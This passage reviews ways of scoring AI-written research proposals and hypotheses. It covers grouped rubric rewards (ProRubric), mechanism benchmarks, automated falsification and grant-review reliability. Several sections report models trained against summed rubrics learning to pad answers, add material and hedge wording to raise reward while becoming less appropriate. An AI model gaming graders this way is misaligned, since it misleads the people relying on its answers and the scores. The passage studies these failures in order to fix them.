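The proposed repair, ProRubric, has a language model sort a question's criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the answer fails any one criterion, the whole product is 0.

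One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria. If their points were simply added up, an answer that didn't send the person to hospital could make up the lost points by describing whiplash. ProRubric sorts the criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests, and clear communication. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels all the group's credit. For example, an answer that presents the accident as non-urgent gets no credit for the emergency group.

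Grouping criteria, so that credit requires meeting all of them, changes which improvements raise a model's expected reward most. Suppose four criteria have equal weight and are met independently. If their scores are summed, making one criterion 10 percentage points more likely to be met adds 2.5% of the total weight to the expected reward, however often the others are met. If the criteria are grouped, the same improvement adds only 1.25% when the other three are each met half the time, but 7.3% when they are each met 90% of the time. A model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion if it often misses the others, and much more from meeting the last one it lacks.

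The team trained the 4B model with several versions of the reward, three times each:

| How the reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria counted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
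| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall mark from a judge reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so compensation caused part of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the same reversal to what rubrics leave out, and both explanations can be right. Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria made almost no difference. The result for weights matters for proposals because giving the experiment more weight is the obvious first fix.

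The evidence for ProRubric's particular design is weaker. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, while the three ProRubric runs differed from each other by up to 5.3. A judge that saw the whole checklist and gave a single mark out of 10 did just as well. In all the successful versions, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. ProRubric's judge reads a paragraph describing each group and gives one verdict, so the product in the formula describes what the judge should do, and no program calculates it.

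Even after the repair, training left the model's answers much less appropriate than before. The team describes this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of what the coverage criteria required. But a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, and the model still gained by adding material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the plain sum. In the editing test, removing the key recommendation lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points, and naming an extra item raised it by the same amount.

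The results also depend on who judges. Two AI judges, shown no rubric, compared answers from before and after training with the summed rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the pairs it decided firmly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2% of its own. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently favored completeness despite the added length. Graders of proposals face the same choice between a full plan and a focused one, so two competent judges could disagree about whether a repaired rubric had improved anything.

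### Rescoring the catalyst proposals

In the catalyst example, suppose a funder puts the five criteria about the mechanism and its test (cause, causal steps, rival explanation, discriminating experiment and refuting result) in one group, and the five about conduct (prior work, methods, significance, risks and timeline) in another. Proposal A meets every conduct criterion but fails the mechanism-and-test group because it has no rival explanation, discriminating experiment or refuting result. Proposal B passes the mechanism-and-test group but fails on conduct. Grouping withholds credit for A's mechanism, but both proposals score 0.5 because each passes one group.

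A's causal story now earns nothing, but its timeline and list of risks still make up for the missing experiment because the funder adds the two groups' scores together. To prevent this, the funder has to make the mechanism-and-test group a condition for any credit. A then scores 0 and B still scores 0.5.

How the funder groups the criteria also matters. If the cause and the causal steps are grouped separately from the three criteria for testing, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, a wider gap in A's favour than under the plain sum. A language model that sorted criteria by topic might well produce this grouping, since proposals usually describe the mechanism and the experiment in different parts. The credit for an untested mechanism disappears only when the mechanism and its test earn credit together or not at all.

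Making a group compulsory has drawbacks. A copy of B that didn't state a refuting result would get 0, the same as A, although its experiment would be just as informative as B's. The judge's errors also matter more. If a judge recognises each criterion that a proposal meets 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognise all five only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and B will score 0 the rest of the time. In training, a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all get the same score. When the ProRubric team merged every criterion into a single group, all the attempts got the same score in about two-thirds of the sets.

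There is some evidence that such strictness can backfire. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied rubrics in which one criterion makes sense only if another holds. An answer should get less credit for its use of evidence, for example, if its facts are wrong. They compared a plain sum, a hard gate that removes the dependent credit entirely, and a partial discount. With one prerequisite, the discounted credit is

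$$\hat{q} = p\,\big[r + (1 - r)\lambda\big]$$

where $p$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the text meets the criterion, $r$ is the estimate for its prerequisite, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite is missing. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones.

On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 after training with the plain sum, 54.6 with the hard gate and 62.9 with the discount. The order was the same on a writing benchmark and a legal one, and with a second model. Lv and colleagues attribute the gate's low scores to noisy judging, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. However, these benchmarks are themselves scored with rubrics, and the ProRubric experiments showed that a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. On the physicians'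 criteria, the ProRubric team found no advantage for partial credit within groups (36.3, against 36.8 for all-or-nothing).

For the catalyst, the funder could treat the discriminating experiment as a strong prerequisite for the two points about the causal story. A would keep 0.4 of those two points and score 0.54, while B would stay at 0.60.

| Scoring rule | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---:|---:|
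| Plain sum | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Plain sum, discriminating experiment counted three times | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Three groups: mechanism, test, conduct | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Two groups: mechanism and test, conduct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two groups, mechanism and test compulsory | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Story points discounted without a discriminating experiment | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The discount is easy to defeat. If A only announced a discriminating experiment, and the judge gave this a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, A's score would rise to 0.67 and A would lead again. About 23% would be enough for a tie. If a judge accepts the announcement in place of the experiment, no way of combining verdicts can correct that error.

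B's mechanism is also untested when the funder reads the proposal. The compulsory group withholds credit from mechanisms that nobody plans to test, but it gives a planned test the same credit whether the mechanism has strong support or none. A rubric needs a criterion for evidence supporting the mechanism to distinguish these cases.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) wrote a criterion that addresses this question. They combined three biological databases into a network and extracted 550 paths, each leading from an enzyme through several intermediate steps to a rare disease. Six language models then wrote hypotheses about how the enzyme might affect the disease. Depending on the condition, a model was given only the enzyme, the enzyme and the disease, or the full path between them.

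AI judges scored all 13,200 hypotheses from 1 to 5 on relevance, mechanistic detail, testability, novelty and evidence proportionality (how well the strength of the claim matches the evidence). The criteria came from sessions with eight experts. Three experts also rated evidence proportionality for 55 of the paths without knowing which condition had produced each hypothesis.

| What the model saw | Total score (5–25), AI judges | Evidence proportionality, AI judges | Evidence proportionality, experts |
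|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Enzyme and disease | 16.68 | 2.58 | 2.11 |
| Full path, asked to pick out its most meaningful step | 15.14 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Full path, asked to weigh its steps first | 14.96 | 2.78 | 3.18 |

The models got their highest totals when they had the endpoint of a path but no evidence about the intermediate steps. All three experts flagged such hypotheses as speculative on 50 of the 55 paths. The rubric had a criterion for this fault, but scores on it fell by only about 0.2 points, and the gains in relevance, testability and novelty were several times larger. A criterion about evidence is therefore of limited use when scores are summed and fluent invention can earn more points on other criteria.

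The AI judges' ratings also differed much less than the experts' between the enzyme-and-disease condition and the better full-path condition, by 0.23 points compared with 1.37. The instructions may explain some of this gap. The AI judges knew what each model had seen, and a model without the path could still get a high mark by labelling its idea as speculative or relying on well-established biochemistry.

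Evidence proportionality was also the criterion on which the AI judges agreed least. The correlation between the main judge's scores and a second judge's was 0.668, compared with 0.839 for testability. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, which is plausible. A judge can score testability by finding a test in the text, but deciding whether a claim is too strong requires assessing how well each piece of evidence supports it.

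The scoring guide limits a confident but unsupported mechanism to 3 points "regardless of fluency". This rule is sensible for grading but risky for training, because a model can learn to write "may" more often. The guide's examples show how much wording can matter. One hypothesis, which gets 15 out of 25, states that a shortage of the enzyme CDO1 worsens primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a rare disease in which the body makes too much oxalate, and gives a route by which this happens. Another, which gets 25, proposes a different route from the same enzyme to the same disease, hedges each step, and adds a test of whether vitamin B6 would reverse the effect. The second hypothesis is better, and the added test is a real improvement, but it gets full marks for a mechanism that is still untested. Okonkwo and colleagues note that they don't claim anyone has validated it.

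Three experts reviewed all 550 paths and rejected none, but they considered only about 40% to be directly supported at every step. The rest run through loosely related database entries. A hypothesis can follow one of these paths faithfully and still be no more reliable than the path's least supported step.

A control experiment suggests that the evidence proportionality criterion measures something the other criteria do not. When Okonkwo and colleagues scrambled the intermediate steps but kept the enzyme and the disease the same, the average score for evidence proportionality fell from 2.81 to 2.01, while the average for novelty hardly changed (2.79 to 2.78). A rubric that scored only novelty would have given the scrambled biological pathways almost the same score as the real ones.

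### Scoring what a hypothesis predicts

MechHypoBench, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, scores the predictions that follow from a hypothesis instead of its wording. Each of its 300 tasks starts with a causal claim from a published paper, which the team turns into a set of equations that serve as the hidden mechanism. They then match the variables in a real dataset from an unrelated source to the parts of the mechanism, use the equations to compute an outcome for each record, and add noise. They also replace the original terms with neutral labels so that an AI agent can't recognise the topic and recall the paper.

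The agent analyses some of these records and writes a hypothesis. The team holds back other records and uses them for matched comparisons, in which two situations differ in exactly one respect and the outcome may rise, fall or stay the same. The interpreter, a separate language model that sees the hypothesis but none of the data, gives a probability for each of the three answers. The agreement score is the share of comparisons on which its most probable answer is right:

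$$\mathrm{MCA}(h) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_t\, p_h(t \mid q) = \Delta(q)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of comparisons, $p_h(t \mid q)$ is the probability the interpreter assigns to answer $t$ after reading hypothesis $h$, and $\Delta(q)$ is the direction the hidden mechanism produces. The bracketed term is 1 when $t$ matches $\Delta(q)$ and 0 otherwise.

| What the interpreter read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
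|---|---:|---:|
| The true mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| A correct verbal description | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypotheses from the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypotheses from AI-Scientist-v2, a system built for research | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched hypotheses | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent's hypotheses contained much of the truth but fell well short of a correct description in words. A task is hard if simple trends in the visible data point the wrong way on at least six of ten comparisons. An agent that reports the obvious pattern and adds a convincing cause will do badly on hard tasks, as it should on a test of mechanisms.

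On hard tasks, mismatched hypotheses scored higher than several of the agents. A confident account of the wrong mechanism still makes definite predictions, and some will be right by luck. Missing answers also lowered the agents' scores. Agents produced no valid hypothesis on between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the agent and its setup, and Xie and colleagues gave these the score for an empty page.

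A second measure reveals the lucky guesses. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the interpreter gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. Mismatched hypotheses did worst, scoring 3.15 on hard tasks, which means a typical probability of about 4% for the right answer. The best agent scored 1.32, still worse than the 1.10 that an interpreter would have scored by giving each of the three directions an equal chance. Even the best agent's hypotheses therefore often left the interpreter confidently wrong on hard tasks.

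Another experiment, by Xie and colleagues, bears on criteria such as "states a refuting result". They told two agents to record each finding, the evidence for it and what might falsify it, and to consult the record before writing a hypothesis. On 40 tasks, this raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while giving the agents ready-made summaries of how outcomes varied across conditions raised it by 10. Listing possible falsifiers seems to do little to improve a hypothesis if the agent has overlooked the evidence that would falsify it.

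The method is limited because its outcomes come from equations. The records are as messy as real data, but nature may not behave like a mechanism condensed from a paper. The interpreter is also a language model, and it misread or could not resolve 12% to 17% of the comparisons even when the description was correct. Two different mechanisms would score equally where they predict the same directions, as the rival explanations for the catalyst do for its output over time.

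The greatest limit of this kind of benchmark is still that it can't score a new proposal, because there are no known answers to score against. It can show which AI systems tend to write accurate mechanisms, and a funder might reasonably trust a system with a better record.

Part of the method could still help with new proposals. A grader could give an interpreter the proposed mechanism and ask what the planned experiment would show, then do the same with a rival mechanism. If the predictions match, the experiment can't separate the two. For Proposal A, output should fall under both explanations. For Proposal B, activity should survive in the inert gas if by-products are responsible, but fall if merging particles are. The grader doesn't need to know the true mechanism, although someone has to supply the rival. Xie and colleagues did not try this check.

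### Testing hypotheses automatically

Where relevant data already exist, an AI system can go further and test the claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. It is called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation.

POPPER starts with a claim, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One AI agent predicts something measurable that should be true if the claim is right. It sees only the names and descriptions of the available datasets, so it can't base its choice of test on promising numbers. A checker discards tests that have little to do with the claim. A second agent writes code to run the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least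 as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

Running many tests and stopping at a good one would produce false discoveries, so POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If there is no relationship, the e-value averages at most 1. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false acceptance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the product has to reach 10. A weak result produces an e-value below 1, which lowers the product, so unsuccessful tests count against the claim.

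The first test for ZAP70 looked for physical contact between its protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway. It found none (p = 1.0), and the product fell to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity rose and fell with that of related genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the product to 2.67. The third gave no p-value. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits (p = 0.00047), and the product reached 30.78, enough to accept the claim. These figures are consistent with $\kappa = 0.5$ if the third test counts as a complete failure.

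The team tested POPPER on three sets of claims. When they randomly shuffled the data to destroy any relationship, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the claims, close to the 10% it was designed to allow. It accepted 58% to 64% of the claims the team treated as true. Nine computational biologists given the same kind of task had similar rates and took almost ten times as long. Without the relevance checker, false acceptances rose to about 30% or more on the two sets of biological claims. These tests used 2024 models, so current ones would probably do better.

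POPPER tests whether existing data contradict the null hypothesis, which no rubric can do. Nusrat and Nusrat did a similar check by hand, comparing the hypotheses from KOSMOS with random sets of genes. A funder could require such a check before awarding any points for a mechanism, so that a fluent account would earn nothing on its own.

However, POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no relationship, not the proposed mechanism. When it fails, the mechanism is unvalidated but not refuted. When it succeeds, every mechanism that predicts the same relationship gains equal support. Suppose a database of used catalysts showed that those with more carbon on them were less active. POPPER could reject "no relationship" with confidence. But catalysts that have run longer would have both more carbon and larger metal particles, so the pattern would appear even if heat did all the damage. The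 shuffled data in the team's tests contained no relationships, so those tests show that the system can recognise noise but provide little evidence about whether it can recognise a misleading correlation.

Fa and Culjak (2026) make a related objection in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two AI agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none, using only defensible methods. Both succeeded. One found that people with 10 nmol/L more vitamin D scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The other found essentially no difference (p = 0.855).

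The example is a little weaker than it looks. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The two analyses therefore lead to different conclusions about whether there is a link worth reporting, but their numbers are compatible. The agents had also been told what to find. The example still shows how easily someone could attach a significant p-value to a mechanism they already favoured and earn credit on a rubric item that required "supporting data". Fa and Culjak want every such claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, and they argue that AI makes these attempts easy to produce, just as it does supporting analyses.

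A quick attempt is worth little if the agent does it badly. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from statistics course notes. Each gives an agent a question and a dataset but no method. In one task, the question was whether tumours with more mutations also had a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values but still used a method that they distort, and it reported a strong association. A rank-based method found none. Some judges in the soundness tests made a similar mistake when they approved a plan despite identifying a serious omission in it.

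Miao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated datasets for which a program had already computed the right p-value. The reward depended mostly on how close the model came to that value, so a persuasive explanation couldn't increase the reward. The model outperformed GPT-5.4, and its success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. This suggests that training can make automated testing more reliable where someone can compute the answer. But the answer key includes only one analysis per question, so it may penalise a defensible alternative. A valid p-value also rules out only chance as an explanation.

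Fa and Culjak conclude that more analysis can't replace a discriminating experiment, and they expect AI systems with access to automated laboratories to run such experiments eventually. For the catalyst, Proposal B includes the measurement that matters. Existing records could replace it only if someone had already heated the same catalyst without reactants and recorded the result.

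## How expert reviewers can catch untested mechanisms

A scoring rule that withholds credit from untested mechanisms works only if a reader notices that the test is missing. Funders usually rely on experts for this. Several procedures could help experts notice more missing tests, but the evidence for these procedures is uneven, and all of them are limited by the experts' own judgement.

### How far grant reviewers agree

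In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and compared 43 reviewers' assessments of a common set of 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses also gave different scores.

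That result probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because NIH eventually funded all 25 projects, and a sample without weak applications can't show whether reviewers recognise them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, illustrate this with 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. They estimated the reliability of a single reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It was about 0.37 for the full set, but much lower and sometimes zero when they kept only the top-scoring applications.

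Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviewers helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of one reviewer and $k$ is the number of reviewers. At the Research Council of Norway, where $r$ was 0.23, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.47. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the council would need 11 reviewers per application. The other three funders would need 8 to 14.

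Replacing the harshest and most lenient reviewers would barely reduce disagreement, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in it. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they knew of more things to disagree about. Reviewers required to read in depth disagreed about 6% less.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes very high agreement among experts who assess applications to a European research programme. But reviewers can give similar scores without distinguishing stronger applications from weaker ones. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one with the smallest disagreements also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

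Experts seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because two reviewers will agree more often by chance when most applications fall below the funding line. A polished proposal with an untested mechanism will probably score near the top, where reviewers agree least.

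How often reviewers agree also depends on what they are asked. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot in which reviewers for 23 journals answered set questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed 72% of the time about flow and structure, but only 53% about whether the data supported the interpretation.

Disagreement among reviewers can be useful, because one reviewer may notice a flaw, such as a missing control, that the others miss. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. An average score can hide a single reviewer's objection, so a funder looking for flaws should collect the objections and have someone check each one.

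### Marking each link in the mechanism

Reviewers can check a mechanism more easily if its author breaks it into links and marks each one as observed, inferred or proposed. A link is observed if someone has measured it, inferred if it follows from other observations together with an assumption, and proposed if nobody has looked. The author gives a source for every observed link and states the assumption behind every inferred one. For the catalyst that loses activity, the result might be:

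| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction produces by-products | Observed | Measurements of the reactor's output |
| By-products settle on the catalyst | Observed | Other groups' studies of used catalysts |
| The deposits cover the active sites | Inferred | Assumes that deposits form where the reaction takes place |
| Covered sites, and not heat, cause the loss of activity | Proposed | None |

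The reviewer then opens the source for each observed link and checks that the study measured that link in a comparable system. A link observed in mice should be described as observed in mice, as the failures in the liver organoids showed. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the planned experiment tests a link that is only inferred or proposed. Proposal A's 200 hours of measurements would not test any such link.

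This procedure is a recommendation, and its effect on what reviewers catch is untested. The best support for it is indirect. In the HypoKG study, experts accepted every biological path as a whole but found weak steps in most of them.

Most of the time this check takes is spent reading. At ten minutes per source, a mechanism with six observed links takes an hour, which is more than many reviewers spend on a whole proposal. To save time, a funder could have reviewers check two links at random, plus the one the conclusion depends on most. Reviewers will also disagree about some labels, especially whether a link is observed or inferred, for the same reason that journal reviewers disagreed about whether data supported an interpretation.

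### Searching for prior work and contrary evidence

Reviewers find more when they know what to look for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in natural-language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents were copied and to search for the originals. The study concerns originality, so it applies to mechanisms only by analogy, but it illustrates what a directed search can find.

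The experts read 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from the system that Si and colleagues had built, and each of twelve experts chose three out of five on a topic they knew well. The other 14 were examples that AI research teams had already published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document for similarity to earlier work:

| Score | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point |
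| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The method resembles earlier work, but no small set of papers accounts for it |
| 2 | The resemblance is very slight |
| 1 | The document is completely original |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the supposed source papers' authors and adjusted the scores according to the replies. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a 4 or a 5, or 36% including documents whose source authors they could not reach. Only two documents received a 1.

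One of the copied documents was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si and colleagues had published as an example. It reproduced the method of a 2023 paper in new vocabulary, with a "resonance graph" in place of a "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the expert reviewers in the original study had missed it.

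The instruction to look for copying probably accounts for much of the difference, but the experts also worked on topics they had chosen and were not scoring several other qualities at once. A firmer test would give the same documents to two groups of similar experts and tell only one group to look for copying. The study also lacked a comparable search of human proposals. Gupta and Pruthi looked for complaints of copying in old reviews of human-written conference papers and found rates between 0.8% and 6.3%, but those reviewers had not been told to look for copying.

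Directed search also produces false accusations. The confirmed scores imply that source authors gave a verdict on 18 documents and moved six below 4, so about a third of the accusations failed when someone who knew the earlier paper well checked them. Without that check, the headline figure would have been much less trustworthy.

The equivalent instruction for a mechanism is to assume the explanation is wrong and look for an observation that contradicts it. A reviewer of the catalyst proposals would search for catalysts that lost activity without any deposits, or stayed active despite heavy deposits. The reviewer should then show the finding to the proposal's author, who may know why it doesn't apply.

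This search is harder than a search for copying. A copied method has an original that someone can find, but a mechanism nobody has tested may have no published evidence against it. Negative results also often go unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Reviewers should therefore leave a link marked as proposed when the search finds nothing.

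Software can do some of the searching, but it often fails to find the right paper. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies when shown the originals beside them, but only 68.5% and 51.3%, respectively, when they had to find the originals through an academic search engine. Gupta and Pruthi also tried Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, on 36 copies, and it caught none. Current models would probably do better, but a reviewer would still be unwise to treat an empty result as proof of originality.

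### ScholarEval as a reviewer's assistant

Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *SCHOLAREVAL*, built a system that searches for evidence on each part of a proposal. It lists the proposed methods, then retrieves papers that used something similar and summarises their results. For each method, it reports supporting evidence, contradictory evidence and suggestions, with citations. A separate part of the system compares the proposal's claimed contributions with earlier work.

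The team tested it on 117 research ideas in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, for which experts had checked 1,076 points taken from real reviews. A language model scored from 1 to 5 how well the system's feedback covered each point. The best version averaged 2.77, compared with 2.28 for o4-mini-deep-research, an OpenAI research agent. This is a clear improvement, but the best version still missed or only touched on much of what human reviewers raised.

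In the user study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and completed 46 evaluations without knowing which system had written the feedback. They rated ScholarEval's feedback higher for usefulness (7.80 against 6.56) and for help in refining the idea (7.31 against 6.12). They also found more references they would use in their research (2.66 per evaluation against 1.09). Each evaluation took an expert about an hour, including writing the idea. ScholarEval can take around 12 minutes and cost up to $3 per idea.

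The experts judged whether the feedback helped them, so the study doesn't show that they caught more unsound plans. ScholarEval's own verdicts in SoundnessBench were far too lenient. Moussa and colleagues also warn that ScholarEval may misjudge methods that the literature has not yet proved, and the same should apply to new mechanisms. It therefore seems better suited to pointing reviewers to papers than to giving verdicts.

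### Asking for a rival explanation and a refuting result

A reviewer can do the check suggested earlier for an AI interpreter by hand. The reviewer writes down one rival explanation before reading the experimental plan, then asks whether the experiment would turn out differently if the rival were true instead of the proposed mechanism. The proposal's author should also name a result that would count against the mechanism, in enough detail that a small effect can't later be called a success. For example, "activity falls by more than half in the inert gas" is specific enough, unlike "the data do not support our model."

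No one has tested whether this procedure helps reviewers of AI-generated proposals. The nearest evidence comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal's reviewers assess the question and the plan before anyone collects data. The journal then agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

*Preregistration in practice* summarises a comparison by Scheel and colleagues (2021), who found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Experts had approved the plans for the registered reports, but their approval was a poor guide to whether the hypothesis would hold up. This is reasonable, because the reviewers' job was to judge whether the study could answer the question.

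The 96% overstates how often psychologists' ideas are right, because researchers and journals often leave failures unpublished and researchers sometimes rewrite a hypothesis to fit the result. The 44% may be too low for ordinary hypotheses, since scientists may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that found smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both mixed registered reports with studies whose researchers had only filed a plan in advance.

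Review before data collection doesn't seem to make research worse or less novel. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty. Researchers who write registered reports may have been more careful to begin with, so the format may not explain all of the difference in rigour.

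Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using preregistration (filing a plan in advance) as a filter for good science. A strict rule would penalise exploratory work, because researchers often can't specify the analysis beforehand. She also expects authors to put their effort into whatever the filter detects. Both objections apply to requiring proposals to name a result that would refute their mechanism. Authors could learn to name results that will never occur, so the reviewer has to ask whether the refuting result could plausibly happen.

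A commitment is also of little use if nobody reads it. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, which found that only 5% of individual reviewers mentioned opening the preregistration. A funder that asks applicants to state what result would refute their mechanism should have someone compare that statement with the final report.

### Hiding the author and scoring before discussion

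Reviewers may give a mechanism more credit if they know it comes from a famous laboratory, or less if they know an AI system wrote it. An administrator can hide the source by removing names and institutions and rewriting every proposal in one template and style. The rewriting matters because the AI plans in the Kavli IPMU study were recognizable by their style and structure, while the restyled proposals of Si and colleagues were not. Asking reviewers to guess each proposal's source after scoring shows whether this worked.

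Hiding the author's identity also hides their record, which is useful for judging whether a team can do the work. A funder can handle this by having reviewers score the mechanism and its test first and learn who the applicants are only when they score feasibility. This arrangement is sensible, but it has not been tested as a way to catch untested mechanisms. Experts would also still tend to find familiar ideas more probable, and a rewritten proposal may be just as persuasive as the original.

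The evidence for scoring independently before discussion is better. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers among four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 cancer applications. Three reviewers scored each application before a panel met, then the panel discussed the better-scoring half and scored again. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

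| Agreement | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within a panel | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.052 |

Discussion made the members of each panel agree with one another but not with the other panels. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, and the fourth panel dropped it without discussion. For the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.71 to 1.31 points on the nine-point scale. With so few applications, the widening fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), but there was no sign that discussion moved the panels' scores closer together.

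The recordings show how a group can settle on a score. In one meeting, three reviewers had each announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very high score given the concerns they had raised. All three changed to a 5. Wu adds that reviewers tend to change their scores more when discussion lowers them than when it raises them, so one confident critic can have a large effect.

Discussion can still correct mistakes, as it did when researchers in the TASTE study had misread a proposal. Reviewers could each submit scores and objections alone, discuss only matters of fact, and then score again in private, with the funder keeping both sets of scores. If agreement rises sharply after discussion, the funder can send a few of the same proposals to a second panel to see whether it reaches the same view, though this doubles the reviewing work for those proposals.

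### Planting proposals with known flaws

Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, since a whole panel can miss the same flaw. A funder can measure how often reviewers catch flaws by including proposals with planted ones. It takes a sound proposal and makes one change, such as removing the control that separates two explanations, or citing a paper as evidence for a link the paper never measured. Some reviewers see the original and others see the altered version. The funder then counts how often reviewers of the altered version name the flaw, and how often reviewers of the original raise the same objection, which would be a false alarm.

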